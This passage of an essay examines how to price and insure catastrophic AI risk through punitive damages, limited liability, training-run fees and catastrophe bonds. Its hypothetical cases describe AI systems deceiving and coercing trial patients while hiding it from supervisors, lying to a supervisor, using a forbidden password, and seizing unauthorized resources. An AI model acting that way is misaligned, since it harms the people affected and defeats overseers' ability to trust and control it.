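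In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues use terrorism insurance to argue against the view that such risks are uninsurable. In the autumn of 2001 people considered it a lost cause, and now a large industry sells it. The U.S. Treasury estimates that insurers earned as much as $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, not counting insurers owned by their own customers. So a market can exist without reliable probabilities. But the law obliges insurers to offer this cover, and the government would pay most of the largest losses. The terrorism market shows that buyers and sellers can agree on a price under those conditions, but not that the price matches the risk.

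A government cannot use Gen Re's remedy of excluding a disaster by contract, because the public would still bear the loss. If officials leave the disaster out of their calculations because they have no probability for it, they treat its expected cost as zero, which is probably a worse estimate than most forecasters would give.

Officials can sometimes avoid choosing a single probability by calculating how likely a disaster must be for a safety rule to pay for itself. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly chance without the rule is above 1 in 5,000. If all the credible estimates lie between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the rule is worth having whichever is right. If they run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, the answer depends on which forecasters the officials believe and how they average the estimates.

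## Punitive damages and catastrophe bonds: charging for harm before it happens

Once officials have estimated the probability of an AI disaster, they still need a way to make the company that creates the risk pay for it. Ordinary liability makes the company pay after the harm, which works for a small loss such as a lost file but not for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Two proposals would charge the company beforehand, one through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms and the other through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens.

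### What a firm can pay

The imaginary AI service has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $40 million a year. If the company behind it has $5 billion in assets, it can expect to pay only $10 million a year, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $30 million. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, meaning it lacks the assets to cover its possible liabilities.

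This reduces how much the company will spend on safety. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster saves society $20 million a year but saves the company only $5 million, so the company will not pay $8 million a year for it. A safeguard that cuts the damage from $20 billion to $10 billion is worth nothing to the owners, who lose everything either way.

The leading AI developers are much richer than this, but their possible liabilities are larger too. Insurers that specialize in AI told Hindustan Times that these liabilities could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion, which no company could pay. If an AI disaster killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue.

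One partial remedy is to make rival firms pay what the liable firm cannot. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which officials might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Five firms worth $5 billion each could together cover the whole $20 billion disaster, but only 2.5% of a $1 trillion one. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil similarly estimates that joint liability would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

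### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge AI companies for the risk of a catastrophe when deciding smaller cases that resemble one. Courts normally order *compensatory damages*, which repay the plaintiff's loss. They can add *punitive damages*, usually when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. Under Weil's proposal, the punitive damages would equal the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the company to pay for.

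In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that among the 100 patients gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

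For the imaginary service, punitive damages need to total $30 million a year. If three related cases reach court each year, each one costs the company an extra $10 million. The safeguard that halves the chance of disaster now saves the company $15 million a year in punitive damages as well as the original $5 million. The total of $20 million equals the safeguard's yearly value to society.

Not every case is an equally good warning. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the money:

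S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that the company could not pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the expected total of all such payable losses. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of disaster falls when the company takes precautions against this kind of injury. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the cases.

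Suppose the three cases involve losses of $50,000 each:

| What the AI agent did | Fall in disaster risk when precautions halve this harm | Elasticity | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to its supervisor to hide a mistake | 50% | 1 | $20 million |
| Used a password it had orders not to use | 20% | 0.4 | $8 million |
| Deleted the wrong file | 5% | 0.1 | $2 million |

The total is still $30 million, but most of it now comes from the case that most resembles a disaster.

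Weil prefers this to a tax because, he argues, the risk that an AI company adds is hard to measure in advance, while investigators can often trace an injury to a particular system. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, scientists know roughly how much a tonne adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne.

### The court still needs the probability

The $30 million depends on the same two estimates as every other price for this disaster, a 1 in 500 chance and a $20 billion loss. If the jury believes an expert who puts the chance at 1 in 50, the company pays $100 million in punitive damages in each of the three cases. At 1 in 5,000, it pays $1 million in each. If the disaster would cost $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the part the company could not pay rises from $15 billion to $35 billion, so the punitive damages more than double.

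For extinction, the jury would also need to put a price on humanity. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Its developer would owe a millionth of the value of that loss. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the developer would owe $80 billion. If the loss is valued at $543.5 trillion, the figure in the Loss of Control Playbook, it would owe about $540 million.

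Weil suggests calculating N from explicit scenarios. For each way a system could cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were, say, 10% and 2%, their product would be 0.2%, as in the clinical trial example. Adding the products for all the scenarios gives a lower limit for N, because the testers may have missed some scenarios.

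One objection is that a jury cannot estimate the risk reliably. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from case to case. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. He adds that a jury knows more than a regulator would have known earlier, because by then a particular system has failed in a particular way.

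The reply is only partly convincing. A regulator can sometimes defend a safety rule by showing that its benefits exceed its costs at every credible probability, but a court has to set a single amount of damages. The jury's advantage is also smaller than it seems. In his article for technical researchers, Weil says that experts may use the accident to decide which scenarios to study, but must not change the probabilities of those scenarios because of it. They have to estimate what a reasonable person should have believed when the company deployed the system.

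### When warnings are rare

Weil's formula defines CT as the *expected* total of payable losses, but he suggests measuring it by the harm the system actually did, which can be very different. In the clinical trial example, suppose the system had only a 10% chance of failing in this visible way, and would otherwise have caused no payable harm. The company would then face a 10% chance of paying $2 billion, or $200 million on average, which is a tenth of the expected harm. To charge the company for all of the expected harm, the court would have to multiply the award by ten.

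For the imaginary service, the difference depends on how often related cases come up. The table assumes that they happen independently of one another.

| Related cases expected per year | Average yearly payment if the court divides $30 million among the year's actual cases | Award per case needed to collect $30 million a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $28.5 million | $10 million |
| 0.3 | $7.8 million | $100 million |
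| 0.03 | $0.9 million | $1 billion |

A $1 billion award would be 20,000 times the plaintiff's $50,000 loss, and few judges would let it stand. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely, because developers and their insurers could then take excessive risks without expecting to pay.

A company might also deliberately make the warnings rarer. If it cut related cases from three a year to 0.3 without changing the chance of disaster, it would save about $21 million a year under the first method of division. Weil agrees that this is a danger. In a discussion below his summary of the proposal, he suggests giving the elasticities a lot of weight, so that a case leads to large damages only if the cheapest ways of preventing it would also make a disaster less likely. This helps if a court can tell which precautions do both. But a developer that trains its agent to avoid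 only the mistakes customers notice would probably call this a general safety improvement, and the court would need expert evidence to show otherwise.

### Legal barriers and insurance

American law would have to change before a court could award these damages, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove after an AI accident, and judges are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the plaintiff's loss. In both his clinical trial example and the imaginary service, the average award is 200 times the loss. There is also no precedent for damages based on harm that never happened. Trout thinks the scheme might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil believes state courts have the power to make the change but considers legislation more likely, partly because courts could not relax the rules for AI alone.

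He also wants *strict liability*, under which a victim need not prove that the company was careless, and compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. The insurer, as a more cautious party, could then stop a deployment by refusing cover.

Punitive damages are hard to combine with compulsory insurance. Some American states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay a company's punitive damages. In those states the insurer would owe only the compensatory part, so its premium would not reflect the $30 million that Weil wants the company to face. Where insurers may pay, an award 200 times the loss makes coverage harder to price. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, whereas Weil wants to expand them. They also note that scholars disagree about which approach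 would leave society better off. A law that created the damages Weil proposes would probably also have to let insurers pay them.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, starts from the same problem but proposes copying nuclear law for events that caused, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be liable without proof of carelessness, but only up to a limit. It alone would be liable, so victims could not sue other companies in the supply chain. Developers would also have to buy insurance for these events.

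Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a legal limit on liability is less generous to them than it sounds. Trout argues that a limit well above a company's own wealth, backed by insurance, makes more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. With a limit of $20 billion and compulsory insurance for everything above the first $5 billion, victims of the hypothetical disaster could recover their whole loss. Making one company liable also reduces litigation and prevents a single event from producing claims under many companies' policies.

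Trout thinks that raising the liability limit far above about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care. Weil objects that any limit leaves the public to bear the most extreme losses. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening, a $200 billion limit leaves $800 billion of the damage uncovered, which amounts to $1.6 billion in expected loss. Weil argues that limited liability suits nuclear power because engineers know how to run reactors safely, whereas nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe.

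The two schemes also differ in cost. Weil's damages would cost the imaginary company $30 million a year. By Kreps's formula, a reinsurer with no other business would charge about $1.06 billion a year for the $15 billion of cover, almost all of it for capital. If it pooled the contract with nine unrelated ones of the same size, the price would fall to about $130 million. The higher price buys compensation for the disaster's victims. Weil's damages go to people the AI has already harmed, so under his scheme the disaster's victims would still receive no more than $5 billion.

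For disasters too large to insure, Trout proposes a government programme that charges developers a fee for each large training run. This avoids the problem of rare warnings, because the fee is due whether or not a smaller accident happens. Officials would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, for the probabilities. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If people expect 10% to say "1 in 100" and 20% do, those who said it earn a bonus. Experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. To remove a developer's reason to understate the risk, officials could ignore its answers when they set its own fee.

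The method rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so experts who honestly share a mistaken belief would produce the wrong fee. Trout also points out that no government could pay compensation after an existential disaster, so the fee could only deter that risk.

### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers raise money for disasters from investors. The steps are the same as for a hurricane bond:

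1. Investors pay the *principal*, say $100 million, into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays investors a yearly *coupon*, which works like an insurance premium.
3. If a specified event, the *trigger*, happens before the bond expires, some or all of the principal goes to pay for the damage.
4. If the trigger does not happen, investors get their principal back.

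AI Frontiers estimates that investors would lose 2% of the principal a year on average. It adds a margin of four to six times that amount because the risk is new and uncertain:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

With a margin of five times the expected loss, the coupon on a $100 million bond is 12%. The developer pays $12 million a year, of which $2 million covers expected loss and $10 million rewards investors for taking the risk. (Bond traders usually divide the whole coupon above the safe return by the expected loss. On that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 gives 8% to 12%.)

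The formula should not be applied to much rarer events. If a bond lost all its principal in the imaginary service's 1-in-500 disaster, its expected loss would be 0.2% a year and the formula would give a coupon of 1% to 1.4%. The California earthquake bond described earlier had a similar expected loss and paid 2.20%, and investors know far more about earthquakes than about AI accidents.

AI Frontiers proposes tying part of the coupon to the developer's safety practices. Independent auditors would score each developer on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", and those with worse scores would pay a surcharge. If a good score reduced the margin from six times the expected loss to four, a developer would save $4 million a year on a $100 million bond. That is a modest incentive for companies that, according to AI Frontiers, already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The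 index would also have to measure the risk of disaster, not just the quality of a developer's paperwork.

The bond's trigger is harder to design. A court judgment would match payment to the harm but take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but may not match the losses. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court then releases it. Leung and colleagues think no such bond has appeared because there is no accepted measurable trigger. An outage at an AI provider, or its decision to withdraw a model, might have little connection to insurers' losses.

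### Would investors reveal the probability?

Supporters hope that a bond market would also produce the estimate of the probability of catastrophe that courts, insurers and tax offices lack. Investors lose money if they are wrong, so they have more reason to investigate than an anonymous expert answering a survey. If they thought a developer's estimate was too low, they would demand a higher coupon.

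Inferring a probability from a coupon, however, requires knowing what multiple of the expected loss investors demand. Suppose a bond pays 12% a year above the safe return and loses all its principal if the trigger happens. If investors demand twice the expected loss, the implied chance of disaster is 6% a year. If they demand six times, it is 2%. The price alone doesn't show the multiple, which falls when new money enters the market, as it has since 2023.

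Stock market risk would also distort the price of AI bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their principal. Investors would want a higher return for taking that risk, so the bonds' prices would imply a higher chance of disaster than investors believed. AI Frontiers acknowledges the problem and suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

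Much of the information would still come from a modeller. Investors in hurricane bonds rely on an expected loss that a modelling firm calculates from a century of storm data. For AI, the 2% is AI Frontiers' estimate, and investors without better information might simply multiply it. Trout and colleagues doubt that the market would reveal much, because AI companies know far more than outsiders and someone must pay for a careful assessment before a bond can go on sale.

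AI Frontiers argues that even a failed bond sale would be informative, since weak demand at plausible prices would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they do not understand the trigger or already own too many AI shares. Comparisons between bonds would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger on the same day, the supply of money would affect both prices, so the difference between them would help show which developer investors thought more dangerous.

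Catastrophe bond prices would not reflect the very worst events, because investors would not care about losing their principal if they were dead or money had lost its value. If the chance of extinction rose from zero to 1% a year, investors would have no reason to ask for a higher coupon, and the developer would gain nothing from a payout after extinction.

Even in disasters far smaller than extinction, catastrophe bonds would pay too little to matter. According to AI Frontiers, five large developers paying $10 million a year each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, and the hope is to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $500 million is only 2.5% of the hypothetical $20 billion disaster. Because the investors' full principal has to be set aside from the start, covering the $15 billion that the company cannot pay would take more than a fifth of the whole catastrophe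 bond market, which Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* puts at a likely size of roughly $70 billion in 2026. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Laws and bonds as of late 2026

No legislature appears to have adopted Weil's punitive damages, which he was still presenting as a proposal at Harvard College (2026) in February. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers. The governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophes. In July, Trout and colleagues still listed a special liability regime among possible future solutions.

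No one appears to have sold a bond that pays for harm done by AI. By September, no one had issued even a cyber catastrophe bond in 2026 in the market's standard form, which only large institutions can buy, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026). The headline describes AI risk as a "future factor". Older cyber bonds may already carry some AI risk, because attackers can use AI. The investment manager Man Group thinks those bonds are designed well enough to withstand the disruption from Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026).

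Other planned deals would insure the buildings that house AI. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reported in April that insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* describes a fund that would share an insurer's data-centre risks and aims to return more than 15% a year. Neither the bonds nor the fund would pay if an AI system running in an undamaged building caused a disaster.

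A closer precedent is a bond that protects the insurer AXA XL. Evans (2026), in *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*, calls it the first to cover terrorism in the United States. Investors will therefore sometimes accept a risk that depends on what people decide to do. The bond is worth $67.5 million, less than 0.5% of the losses insurers expected from the Treasury's hypothetical attack on Ashburn.
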